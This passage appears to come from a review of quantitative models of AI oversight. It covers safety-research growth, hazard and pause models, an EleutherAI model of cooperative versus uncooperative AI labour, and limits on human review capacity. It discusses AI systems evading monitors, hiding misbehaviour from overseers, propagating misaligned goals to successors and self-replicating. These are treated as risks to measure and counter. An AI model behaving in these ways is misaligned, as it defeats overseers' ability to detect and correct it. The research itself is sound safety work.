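Integrating shows that $S$ approaches $\sqrt2\,e^{t/2}$, which is $\sqrt{2A}$, so oversight grows at half the rate of capability. If both start at 1, then by the time capability reaches 10,000, oversight has 99% of the labour and stands at about 140. Moving the remaining 1% to oversight could not help much. Oversight grows more slowly because of its two exponents. When labour grows exponentially at rate $g$, research under the idea production function settles into growing at rate $\lambda_S g/\beta_S$, which here is $g/2$.

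Li and colleagues give three caveats about drawing policy conclusions from these results. First, the results do not depend on the size of a fixed budget share unless the exponents are exactly equal. Second, preventing an explosion is different from keeping oversight in step, and they have not solved the general problem in which the share changes over time. Third, a policy can greatly change what happens within a given period, including when systems cross a dangerous threshold, even if it does not change the long-run direction.

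The last of these has a substantial effect. With oversight exponents of 1.0 and 0.8, oversight eventually loses, but the formula for $q$ implies that raising its share of labour from 10% to 30% makes the long-run ratio about six times higher at any given level of capability. Capability would have to grow roughly 2,000-fold before the ratio fell back to where it would have been with the smaller share. The blow-up would also come about 40% later. Reading the theorem as proof that safety budgets are futile would ignore these gains, and the paper explicitly rejects that reading.

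Another difficulty is that oversight, $S$, has no natural scale in this model, whereas $A$ is proportional to the amount of AI labour. If one researcher measures oversight as $S$ and another as $S^2$, a quantity that grows as $A^{0.76}$ for the first grows as $A^{1.52}$ for the second. The first would conclude that oversight grows more slowly than $A$ and the second that it grows faster, though both are measuring the same oversight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating $S/A$ as a measure of adequate oversight is an assumption. They recommend measuring the returns exponents of oversight research alongside its budget, which would first require defining a unit of oversight.

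### Safety knowledge and hazard

A group of models from late 2026 supplies such a unit by defining safety knowledge through its effect on the chance of catastrophe. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a takeoff period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An index $F$ of capability runs from 0 to 1 over that period. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard, the probability per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet, is

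$$z(t) = \left[h_{\text{state}}(F) + h_{\text{step}}(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S(t)},$$

where $S$ now stands for the stock of safety knowledge.

State hazard is the danger of using systems of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as they are in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capability advances. Ignoring the effect of knowledge, advancing capability by the same amount at half the speed takes twice as long but incurs the same total step hazard. The distinction follows *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) and goes back to Nick Bostrom. Each extra 0.69 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards.

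Write $z_0$ for the unprotected hazard, the part in square brackets. Taking logarithms gives $\ln z = \ln z_0 - S$, so the hazard falls only while

$$\frac{dS}{dt} > \frac{d\ln z_0}{dt}.$$

Under this rate condition, knowledge must grow faster than the logarithm of the unprotected hazard, meaning safety research must halve the hazard faster than capability doubles it. Both sides of the condition are in the same unit, which was not true of the subtraction $S - C$ or the ratio $S/A$.

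In Gan's numerical scenario, the condition fails. At the usual share of compute, safety research adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, enough to halve the hazard every eight months. But at full speed, the unprotected hazard doubles every 1.8 months on average, rising from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month over an 18-month takeoff. Even if the lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. After accounting for safety knowledge, the hazard still climbs to 1.2 a month, which implies about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month.

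The result depends heavily on the exponential form, in which hazard scales with $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Suppose that unprotected hazard rises with the square of capability $A$, in the race model's sense. A thousandfold rise in capability then multiplies the hazard by a million, and about 14 more units of knowledge cancel that increase. An oversight stock that starts at 1 and grows as $A^{0.76}$ reaches about 190, which would be far more than enough if its units counted as units of knowledge. In the race model, the same stock falls far behind. If hazard depended on the ratio $A/S$ instead of on $e^{-S}$, the race model's pessimistic conclusion would be right. No measurement settles which form is closer to the truth.

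Gan also considers a limit on the level of hazard. To hold the final system's hazard below a ceiling $\bar c$, a lab needs at least

$$S(T) \ge \ln\frac{h_{\text{state}}(1)}{\bar c}$$

when takeoff ends at date $T$. In the scenario the final state hazard is 2.82 a month before any allowance for knowledge, and the ceiling is 0.0492, so knowledge must reduce it by a factor of about 57. That is 5.8 halvings, which take 17.2 months with all compute on safety. The scenario permits 12 months of delay before a rival catches up, which makes 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

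A lab can meet them by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule a year late. Because its compute keeps growing in the meantime, the schedule takes an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times Gan's figure. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

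### Falling hazard and lasting safety

A hazard that falls every year can still make catastrophe certain in the end. The probability of surviving up to date $t$ is $e^{-H(t)}$, where

$$H(t) = \int_0^t z(u)\,du$$

is the cumulative hazard. Survival forever has a positive probability only if $H$ stays finite as $t$ goes to infinity.

Two worlds can both start with a hazard of 5% a year, initially falling by 5% a year, and still have different chances of lasting survival. In the first, the hazard keeps falling at that percentage rate, so $z = 0.05e^{-0.05t}$. In the second, $z = 1/(20+t)$, which also falls forever but by a smaller percentage each year. The two hazards are so close for the first few years that an observer could not tell which world they were in. In the first world, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1, so the chance of lasting survival is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. In the second,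 the chance of surviving to year $t$ is $20/(20+t)$, which is 17% after a century, 2% after 980 years, and tends to zero.

Let $M = S - \ln z_0$ be the margin of knowledge over the logarithm of the unprotected hazard. The rate condition requires $M to keep rising. Lasting safety requires the stronger condition that the integral of $e^{-M}$ is finite. If $M$ grows like $p\ln t$, the integral is finite only when $p > 1$. When $0 < p \le 1$, the rate condition holds every year, but catastrophe still eventually occurs.

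Finite cumulative hazard can also be far too large. Gan's main scenario counts hazard only until takeoff ends, on the assumption that a system still under control by then can help align its successors. A variant lets state hazard continue. With capability fixed and knowledge growing at a constant rate, the hazard falls exponentially, and all the cumulative hazard still to come equals the hazard at the end of takeoff divided by the monthly growth of knowledge. The main scenario's full-speed figures give $0.60/0.086$, or about 7. That is finite, and the chance of surviving it is about one in a thousand. (In the variant, Gan scales the hazards down so that the overall probability of catastrophe stays at 75%.)

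Even within a short takeoff, capping the monthly hazard may raise the total risk of catastrophe. Gan simulates a rule that slows development just enough to stay within the cap. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and the hazards are rescaled to keep full-speed risk at 75%, the rule makes catastrophe about 20 percentage points more likely. The lab waits so long for safety knowledge that a modest monthly hazard adds up to more risk than a severe but brief one.

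Stopping technology altogether would not remove the risk if dangerous systems already exist. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can reduce risk by bringing safety technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety, and that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate. However, in an earlier model (2019), Aschenbrenner found that if risk rises steeply with the scale of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

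### Pauses and slowdowns

When a lab pauses capability research in these models, step hazard stops at once. State hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as long as safety research goes on. Ignoring growth in compute, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard if

$$m\,H_{\text{left}} > h_{\text{state}}(F)\,e^{-S},$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained per month of pause and $H_{\text{left}}$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead. The left side is the future hazard that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the exposure during that month.

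Early in takeoff, the inequality holds by a wide margin. At the start of Gan's scenario, a one-month pause removes about 0.119 of future hazard and adds only 0.002. By month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if the lab pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, and then follows the original schedule.

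A pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the lab restarts with more of it and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In the scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if a year-long pause comes at the start, but raises it if the pause begins after month 12.8. The result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If sudden jumps are disproportionately dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk.

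A permanent limit on research compute has no such benefit when safety research is useless. It lengthens the time spent at every level of capability and so adds state hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, makes the same trade-off explicit. Whether learning or exposure dominates depends on the hazard functions and the productivity of safety research, regardless of the decision-maker's preferences.

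When safety research is productive, slowing capability research can reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than a larger safety budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that complete takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for the labs jointly, stretches takeoff to 69 months and reduces that chance to 4.1%. If the labs keep racing but each raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to 53.6%. The reduction is smaller because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the safety compute produces only about 1.6 times the knowledge per month.

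Rivals make it harder to gain time. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to pause while their compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could secretly catch up or break away. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In the paper's example, an agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries carry out verified safety research.

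### Assumed and fitted parameters

None of these probabilities was estimated from data. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is about 40% under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute doesn't grow, and sets the productivity of safety research at 0.086 units a month so that the pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. Because this figure is derived from a forecaster's judgement, it isn't evidence that safety research is that productive.

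Gan assumes most of the other inputs. In the model, half the hazard is state hazard, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The overall risk is also open to dispute, since surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. Lowering it has a limited effect on feasibility, because Gan scales the hazard and the ceiling down together, which leaves the required productivity unchanged.

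The assumption that knowledge carries over is more fragile. In the main scenario, everything a lab learns from its early systems protects it equally well against much stronger ones. Gan also tries a version in which half of the knowledge becomes useless over the course of takeoff. Knowledge then follows

$$\dot S = \text{new learning} - d\,\dot F\,S,$$

with $d = \ln 2$, so the rate condition requires new learning to cover the losses as well as the growth in unprotected hazard, and the losses grow with the stock. The plan of learning for a year before repeating the old schedule now needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted figure, up from 0.69.

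## A model in which AI systems help build their own monitors

In the growth models above, better AI speeds up oversight research, and the models assume that the AI systems doing this research always work for their overseers. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, dropped that assumption in a 2026 model of whether people can keep control while AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In this model, some systems help with oversight and others undermine it, so the growth of oversight depends partly on how well oversight has worked so far.

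Cooperative systems build monitors, which people and AI systems use to find and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems build ways around the monitors. Growing automation also makes behaviour harder to observe even when no system is hiding anything, because an autonomous research organisation is much harder to check than an assistant that completes a few well-defined tasks. EleutherAI calls this passive opacity. When monitoring falls behind, more uncooperative behaviour survives into the next generation of systems, which leaves less labour for building monitors and more for evading them.

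### Shares, stocks and the clock

Let $A$ now be the total AI labour used to build new AI, and $H_0$ the human labour, which the model holds constant. The two are equal when removing the AI labour would halve the rate of progress. A fraction $q_c$ of AI labour is cooperative and the rest, $q_u = 1 - q_c$, is uncooperative. The human share $q_h = H_0/A$ is the ratio of human to AI labour, so it can exceed 1. It starts at 5, based on the estimate that AI assistance currently speeds up developers by about 20%.

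EleutherAI sorts behaviour into these pools task by task, so one AI system can contribute to both. Behaviour is uncooperative if sufficiently mature later audits of the same system would flag it and if it tends to make successor systems behave the same way.

Three more variables track problems, each per unit of AI labour. Problems that monitors have documented but developers have not fixed make up $b$, fixed problems make up $s$, and unobserved ones make up $e$. Observability and the fixed fraction are

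$$O_{\text{obs}} = \frac{b+s}{b+s+e}, \qquad O_{\text{fix}} = \frac{s}{b+s+e}.$$

In the central calibration, out of every 100 problems today, developers have fixed 28, another 22 are awaiting a fix, and monitors miss 50.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, $\sigma = \ln(A/A_0)$. One unit of $\sigma$ is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of $e$, or about 1.44 doublings. To see why this is convenient, suppose that uncooperative labour and total AI labour grow as

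$$\dot A_u = \Lambda A F_u, \qquad \dot A = \Lambda A F,$$

where $F_u$ and $F$ describe how new production divides between the pools and $\Lambda$ contains everything about its speed. The quotient rule gives $\dot q_u = \Lambda(F_u - q_uF)$, while the clock advances at $\dot\sigma = \Lambda F$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{dq_u}{d\sigma} = \frac{F_u}{F} - q_u.$$

A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore pass through the same sequence of shares at different dates. The full model multiplies the right-hand side by a turnover rate $\gamma = 1.75$ because developers also retire old systems. Turnover changes how quickly the share approaches its long-run level, but not that level.

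### Leakage and self-propagation

New uncooperative labour comes from two sources, and fixes intercept part of each:

$$F_u = (1-O_{\text{fix}})\,G_u, \qquad G_u = k_{cu}q_c + k_{hu}q_h + k_{uu}q_u.$$

The first two terms of $G_u$ represent leakage, meaning uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI systems and people produce by accident, such as by overlooking a flaw in a training process. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, since accidents are unlikely to make systems more cooperative. The last term represents self-propagation. Uncooperative labour may deliberately shape future training, or its traits may persist because new systems inherit much from old ones. When $k_{uu}$ is 1, uncooperative labour reproduces as effectively as cooperative labour.

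Total production is

$$F = q_c + q_h + k_{uu}q_u - \delta\,O_{\text{fix}}\,G_u,$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of intercepted labour that suppression destroys. An output filter discards the flagged work entirely, so its $\delta$ is close to 1. Retraining a system against a failure turns most of the labour to cooperative use, so its $\delta$ is close to 0. The central value is 0.7, and EleutherAI found that its results depend only weakly on it.

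With both leakage rates at 0.062, today's leakage is $0.062 \times 5.95$, or about 0.37 units of uncooperative production, and self-propagation adds only 0.05. Fixes intercept 28% of the total, leaving about 0.30 units out of 5.9, or 5% of production. The existing uncooperative share is also 5%, so the share barely changes.

As AI labour grows, people contribute less and less of the total, and the existing uncooperative pool supplies a larger part of its own replacement. Suppose that human labour has become negligible, $k_{uu}$ is 1 and the uncooperative share is small. Setting its rate of change to zero then gives roughly

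$$q_u \approx k_{cu}\,\frac{1-O_{\text{fix}}}{O_{\text{fix}}}.$$

In this model, if monitoring stays only as good as today's, with developers fixing 28% of problems, the share settles at about 16%, three times its present level. To keep it below 10%, developers would have to fix about 38%.

### Monitoring against passive opacity

The stocks of problems follow

$$\frac{db}{d\sigma} = \frac{F_m}{F} - \rho b - b, \qquad \frac{ds}{d\sigma} = \rho b - s, \qquad \frac{de}{d\sigma} = \frac{F_e}{F} - e,$$

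with

$$F_m = c_m\left(q_c + \frac{q_h}{a_{\text{AI/H}}}\right), \qquad F_e = c_0F + a_{\text{E/M}}\,c_m\,q_u.$$

Cooperative AI systems and people produce monitoring, $F_m$, at a rate set by $c_m$. The factor $a_{\text{AI/H}}$ adjusts for how much better or worse AI systems are at monitoring than people. Developers fix documented problems at rate $\rho$. The term $F_e$ covers new unobserved problems, which come from passive opacity, at $c_0$ per unit of new automation, and from deliberate evasion by uncooperative systems. If $a_{\text{E/M}}$ is 2, a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. The terms $-b$, $-s$ and $-e$ represent dilution, meaning that a given stock counts for less as AI labour grows.

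Adding the equations for $b$ and $s$ gives

$$\frac{d(b+s)}{d\sigma} = \frac{F_m}{F} - (b+s),$$

so with steady production $b+s$ approaches $F_m/F$. In the same way, $e$ approaches $F_e/F$. Observability therefore approaches $F_m/(F_m+F_e)$. When human labour is negligible and the uncooperative share is close to zero, $F$ is close to 1, $F_m$ equals $c_m$ and $F_e$ is about $c_0$, which leaves

$$O_{\text{obs}} \to \frac{c_m}{c_m + c_0}.$$

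This is the model's rate condition, which compares how much monitoring and how much opacity each additional unit of AI labour adds. Observability is 50% when each unit adds equal amounts of both, about 75% when it adds three times as much monitoring as opacity, and 90% when it adds nine times as much.

In Li and colleagues' model, one side of the race usually outgrows the other. Here, as in their borderline case of equal returns, monitoring and opacity both end up growing in proportion to AI labour, and their relative size determines the level at which observability settles. EleutherAI gets this result by holding $c_m$ and $c_0$ constant. If monitoring ideas got harder to find, so that $c_m$ fell by 10% with each doubling of AI labour, then after ten doublings the long-run level of observability would be 26% instead of 50%.

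A problem that monitors observe also remains until developers fix it. In the long run, developers have fixed a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of observed problems, which is 56% at the central fix rate of $\rho = 1.27$.

### Calibration

Only the observed rate of misbehaviour is based on direct measurement. EleutherAI uses a central estimate of 2.5%, drawing on two sources. OpenAI, which monitors its models' written reasoning, reported deception rates in production traffic from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Google DeepMind's Gram audits found sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more natural. Neither source fits the purpose well, because most production traffic has nothing to do with building AI and the audits deliberately give systems incentives to misbehave.

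Converting the observed rate into a true rate requires an estimate of observability. In test environments, monitors catch roughly 30% to 90% of agents hiding side tasks, depending on what the monitors can see. In cybersecurity, the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade. The central observability estimate of 50% comes from this indirect evidence and implies that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative today.

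The fix rate is somewhat better supported. In five recent Anthropic model cards (reports released with new models), misbehaviour scores on a given audit halved about every four months across model generations. To get the fix rate, EleutherAI divides an assumed five-month doubling time for AI labour by this half-life. By contrast, it sets the leakage rate to the value that keeps today's uncooperative share steady in the equations, and it assumes the same rate for future AI developers as for people.

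Nobody measured the two rates in the rate condition. EleutherAI assumed that observability is already at its long-run level of 50% and solved for the passive opacity that would keep it there, which makes $c_0$ almost equal to $c_m$. The group admits that it has no direct evidence of this equilibrium and only speculates that AI development has gone on long enough to reach it. The model can show what follows if monitoring and opacity grow at equal rates, but it is not evidence that they do.

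The values for evasion and self-propagation are also close to guesses. The authors give evasion an advantage of 2 because an uncooperative agent may not survive being caught, while a cooperative one loses less by missing a single case, but they see no strong reason why the value should not be 10. They give self-propagation a value of 1 partly because of Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that either side can copy whatever the other does to turn resources into successors.

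### Where the uncooperative share settles

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. The table shows how single changes to the central calibration affect the long-run share.

| Change to the central calibration | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Three times as much monitoring | just under 10% |
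| Problems fixed six times faster | just under 10% |
| Problems fixed almost instantly | about 8% |
| AI leakage halved | just under 10% |
| Self-propagation 30% weaker | about 10% |
| No self-propagation | about 5% |
| No deliberate evasion | about 18% |
| Self-propagation 4% stronger | 100% |
| AI leakage a third higher | 100% |

The rows for no deliberate evasion, stronger self-propagation and higher leakage come from solving the equations above, and the others from EleutherAI's own results.

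When the share plateaus at 25%, observability has fallen to about 34% and the fixed fraction to 19%. The share would still reach about 18% without deliberate evasion. Most of the rise occurs because human labour, which currently dilutes the uncooperative pool, declines.

Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns because developers can fix only what monitors have found. A sixfold increase raises the fixed fraction of observed problems from 56% to 88%, leaving little more to gain. Tripling monitoring works better, but observability reaches only about 70%, not the 75% given by the simple formula, because some labour remains uncooperative. EleutherAI concludes that safety investment should roughly triple. That recommendation assumes three times the money buys three times the monitoring, but Gan's models of safety research assume much weaker returns.

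On the central path, the uncooperative share rises slowly. AI labour, which is assumed to double 2.4 times a year, overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and takes more than five years from parity to pass 20%. Other parameter values can produce much faster failures. Among simulated worlds that end above 20%, half cross that level within about 1.4 years of parity, and a quarter within five months.

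These simulated worlds come from drawing seven uncertain parameters at random and discarding combinations that would make present-day observability change too quickly. In 35% of them, the uncooperative share ends below 10%. This figure depends heavily on the ranges chosen for parameters such as self-propagation and leakage. Self-propagation ranges from 0.85 to 1.35, so about 62% of draws exceed 1.04, the value at which the central path ends in complete takeover. The leakage range is more favorable, with about 37% of draws below half the central estimate.

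EleutherAI also classifies each world by its share at $\sigma = 220$, by which time AI labour would have grown by a factor of about $10^{95}$. No physical process could continue that long. This doesn't affect the classification of worlds that fail within a few years of parity, but for some of the worlds that pass 10% very late, growth would in reality stop before they reached it.

### Why a clean record cannot certify safety

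Overseers see only the product $O_{\text{obs}}\,q_u$. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that monitors catch half of a 5% uncooperative share or a tenth of a 25% share. If monitors rarely flag good behaviour by mistake, the true rate is at least as high as the observed rate, so an observed rate of 20% proves that the true rate is above 10%. But overseers can't use a low observed rate to put a maximum on the true rate unless they have a separate estimate of observability, which is what uncooperative systems work to reduce.

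In the simulations, a growing uncooperative pool usually does not hide its growth completely, though in principle it could. New evasion adds to an already large stock of unobserved problems, so at first it lowers observability only slightly. Uncooperative systems also need time to build new methods of evasion, and until then monitors catch them at roughly the old rate.

Even a crude check of observed misbehaviour helps predict the outcome. If misbehaviour is above today's level when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome falls from 35% to 29%. If it is at or below today's level, the chance rises to 60%. The same check is more predictive when AI labour is five times human labour, with chances of 22% and 79% respectively.

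Together with the starting figure of 35%, these numbers imply that the earlier check would raise the alarm in about 88% of bad worlds, but also in about two thirds of good ones. The later check would raise it in 93% of bad worlds and about half of good ones, though by then some worlds have already failed. Even a perfect record leaves doubt, because for every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

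A sudden failure should be easier to see than a gradual one. EleutherAI raised leakage abruptly to 0.9 to represent the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which a new model turns out to be thoroughly misaligned. Observed misbehaviour rose, then fell as evasion caught up and hid it. In a comparison world with constant high leakage and only 7% observability, uncooperative labour gradually reached the same near-total takeover without this temporary rise in observed misbehaviour. The argument depends on evasion taking time to build up. If a more capable system were harder to catch from its first day, the rise would be smaller or absent.

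Counting misbehaviour by task also ignores how much is at stake in each task. A system could behave well on nearly every task while waiting for one rare chance to do serious damage, and add almost nothing to the uncooperative share. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction to the model, responds to worries about deception by arguing that a deceiver can distort observations much more easily than the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. That may be true, but the calibration estimates leakage from those same observations, so deception that hid misbehaviour would lower that estimate too.

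### How far each assumption moves the result

The model's boldest simplification is counting all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, although most of it today is not. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI expects the self-propagating fraction to grow and uses the present total as a stand-in for that growth. It also predicts that researchers will find misbehaviour passing between models and sessions as self-propagation becomes more important.

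Some of these channels now have experimental support. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent prompted to be misaligned can pass its goals to a later, ordinary agent through stored notes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student during training. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an openly available model copied itself across several machines. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. These results make a self-propagation rate of zero hard to defend, but none of them measures $k_{uu}$, the rate at which uncooperative labour would reproduce relative to cooperative labour.

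The assumption that leakage stays constant matters almost as much. EleutherAI gives a reason to expect leakage to rise: systems with broader and more ambitious goals will meet more conflicts between those goals and their constraints. A system asked to increase a company's market share has more reasons to cut corners than one asked to do well on a benchmark. The group estimates present leakage at 0.062 to 0.083, and on the central path, 0.083 is enough for complete takeover. Leakage could also fall if AI systems prove to be more careful developers than humans.

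A single self-propagation rate hides differences within the uncooperative pool. Suppose half of the pool reproduces at a rate of 0.8 and half at 1.2, averaging 1. After one generation the faster half makes up 60% of the pool, and the average has risen to 1.04, which is already the tipping point. EleutherAI discusses this effect in an appendix but leaves it out of the model because the extra pools would need parameters that nobody has measured. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a related result, that selection in a population of self-copying agents can push the average rate of unauthorised reproduction above a certified limit even though no agent's rate changes.

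Rates that vary over time also cause problems. Suppose that under one rule, each agent of type X leaves two of type Y and type Y leaves none, while a second rule does the reverse. Either rule alone wipes out the population within two generations, but if the rules alternate, a population that starts with type X under the first rule doubles every generation. Cadotte uses a counterexample of this kind to show that testing each set of controls separately does not establish that switching between them is safe. In EleutherAI's exploratory simulations, moderate fluctuations in leakage and self-propagation cut the proportion of good worlds from 35% to 25–29%, and large fluctuations cut it to 20–27%.

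If harm depends on the amount of uncooperative labour, a stable share may not stop harm from growing. In another of Cadotte's counterexamples, each unauthorised agent leaves fewer than one successor on average, yet their number grows without limit because an expanding authorised population keeps producing them. Uncooperative labour also grows on EleutherAI's good paths. If its share stays at 8% while AI labour grows a thousandfold, uncooperative labour grows a thousandfold too.

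The forecast also assumes that developers and governments never respond to what they see. On the central path, observed misbehaviour would be between 4% and 5%, nearly double today's figure, when the true share crosses 10%, and a lab might well increase monitoring then. In the model, even a late response would help, since tripling monitoring brings the share from the 25% plateau back to about 10%. This is probably too optimistic, because EleutherAI built the model for a small uncooperative pool and left out the possibility that a large one would sabotage cooperative work or overwhelm the labour available for suppression.

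The model's results don't depend on calendar time, but only because fixing, like everything else in the model, is assumed to speed up in step with AI growth. The fix rate is estimated from a half-life of four months, and part of that time may be spent on human decisions and training schedules that more AI labour would not shorten. If known problems still took four months to halve while AI labour doubled every two and a half months, the fix rate would drop to about 0.63 and the central path would end in complete takeover. If growth were six times slower than assumed, the effect would be the same as fixing problems six times faster, and the uncooperative share would fall to just under 10%.

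## Models of human review capacity and workload

EleutherAI's model assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to AI labour, but human working hours do not grow that way. If people have to check AI actions before they take effect, the amount of oversight depends on how many hours the reviewers have and how long each check takes.

### The oversight budget per action

Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the central problem is limited review time. People could judge any single AI action given enough time, but AI systems take too many actions for people to review each one that carefully. Discussions of scalable oversight often focus instead on actions too subtle for any human to understand. If agents submit 10,000 code changes in a month and the reviewers have 1,000 hours, each change gets an average of six minutes. If an expert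 needs two working days to find a hidden vulnerability, the reviewers will almost certainly miss it, even though they have the skill to find it. They have time to investigate only about 60 changes that thoroughly.

Shlegeris expects this limit to matter most for early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. Properly checking a subtle enough action would cost more than the whole AI project, so the check would be impossible in practice.

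The budget per action need not shrink as models improve. During training, an overseer can buy many cheap labels (judgements of the model's work) or a few expensive ones, and developers may prefer expensive labels if larger models learn more from each one. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) measured this trade-off at different budgets. With one training method and low-quality labels at a cent each, buying only cheap labels worked best on a budget of $17 and gave 69% accuracy. On a budget of $4,097, buying only expensive ones worked best and gave 86%. These results show the effect of budget size, but not whether better labels are a better choice for larger models. After deployment, an overseer who must approve every action has less choice, because asking for fewer actions would slow the work.

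Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't cover enough checks of the required quality. High latency means that verdicts arrive late, which leaves agents idle while they wait for approval. It also weakens online training, in which a model learns from feedback on its recent answers.

### When load exceeds capacity

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models throughput growth, building on the earlier condition that overseers must have enough resources to check all the work. The condition is $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of outputs to review in a year, $L$ is the reviewer hours for each output and $C$ is the reviewer hours available. Both sides are in hours, so the model avoids comparing unrelated scales. However, $L$ depends on how thorough a review the institution requires, so an overloaded institution can always satisfy the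 inequality by requiring less thorough reviews. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Suppose volume grows at a yearly rate $g_V$ and hours per item at $g_L$. The load $W = VL$ then grows at $g$, where $1+g = (1+g_V)(1+g_L)$. If capacity grows linearly, by a fraction $a$ of its initial level each year, load reaches capacity when

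$$W_0(1+g)^{t} = C_0(1+at).$$

Dividing by $W_0$, writing $s = C_0/W_0$ for the initial slack and taking logarithms gives

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1+at^*)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

This date always exists if $g$ is positive, because compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth. If capacity is fixed, the second logarithm is zero. Reviewers who start with five times the capacity they need would then run out after $\ln 5/\ln 2$, or about 2.3, years if load doubles yearly, and after about 4 years if it grows 50% a year.

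If capacity instead compounds at a rate $h$, the earlier crossing formula for two exponential curves applies. Load overtakes capacity only if $g > h$, and does so after $\ln s/\ln\frac{1+g}{1+h}$ years.

The table gives the years until fivefold slack runs out.

| Yearly growth of load | Fixed capacity | Capacity adds 20% of its initial level a year | Capacity compounds at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
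| 20% | 8.8 | 16.9 | never |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The formula uses the logarithm of slack because load grows by multiplication. If capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by the time load takes to double, however many reviewers there were before. The formula divides by the growth rate because that rate determines how long each doubling takes. At 30% growth, Naito calculates that doubling capacity adds 2.6 years and that permanently removing 95% of the load adds 11.4. Cutting the growth rate from 30% to 15% would nearly double the remaining time.

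Naito has no measured growth rate for total load. Authors who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more preprints, but that was a one-off increase, and converting it into annual growth of 10–27% requires a guess about how fast adoption spreads. There is no direct evidence on hours per item, and they might even fall, since protocols such as debate aim to reduce them. Naito assumes that hours per item grow by 10–40% a year and that initial slack is between two and ten. In the median simulation, capacity runs out in the fifth year.

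The model also applies only where anyone may submit work, as in patent examination or academic peer review. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding reviewers or slowing or pausing low-priority agents. That would keep review meaningful but leave AI capability unused, which a company with competitors may be unwilling to accept.

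### Waiting times below full capacity

Reviewers can fall badly behind before load reaches capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that handles randomly arriving tasks one at a time. If $u$ is load as a share of capacity, $m$ the average time the team spends on a task and $v$ the standard deviation of that time divided by its average, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

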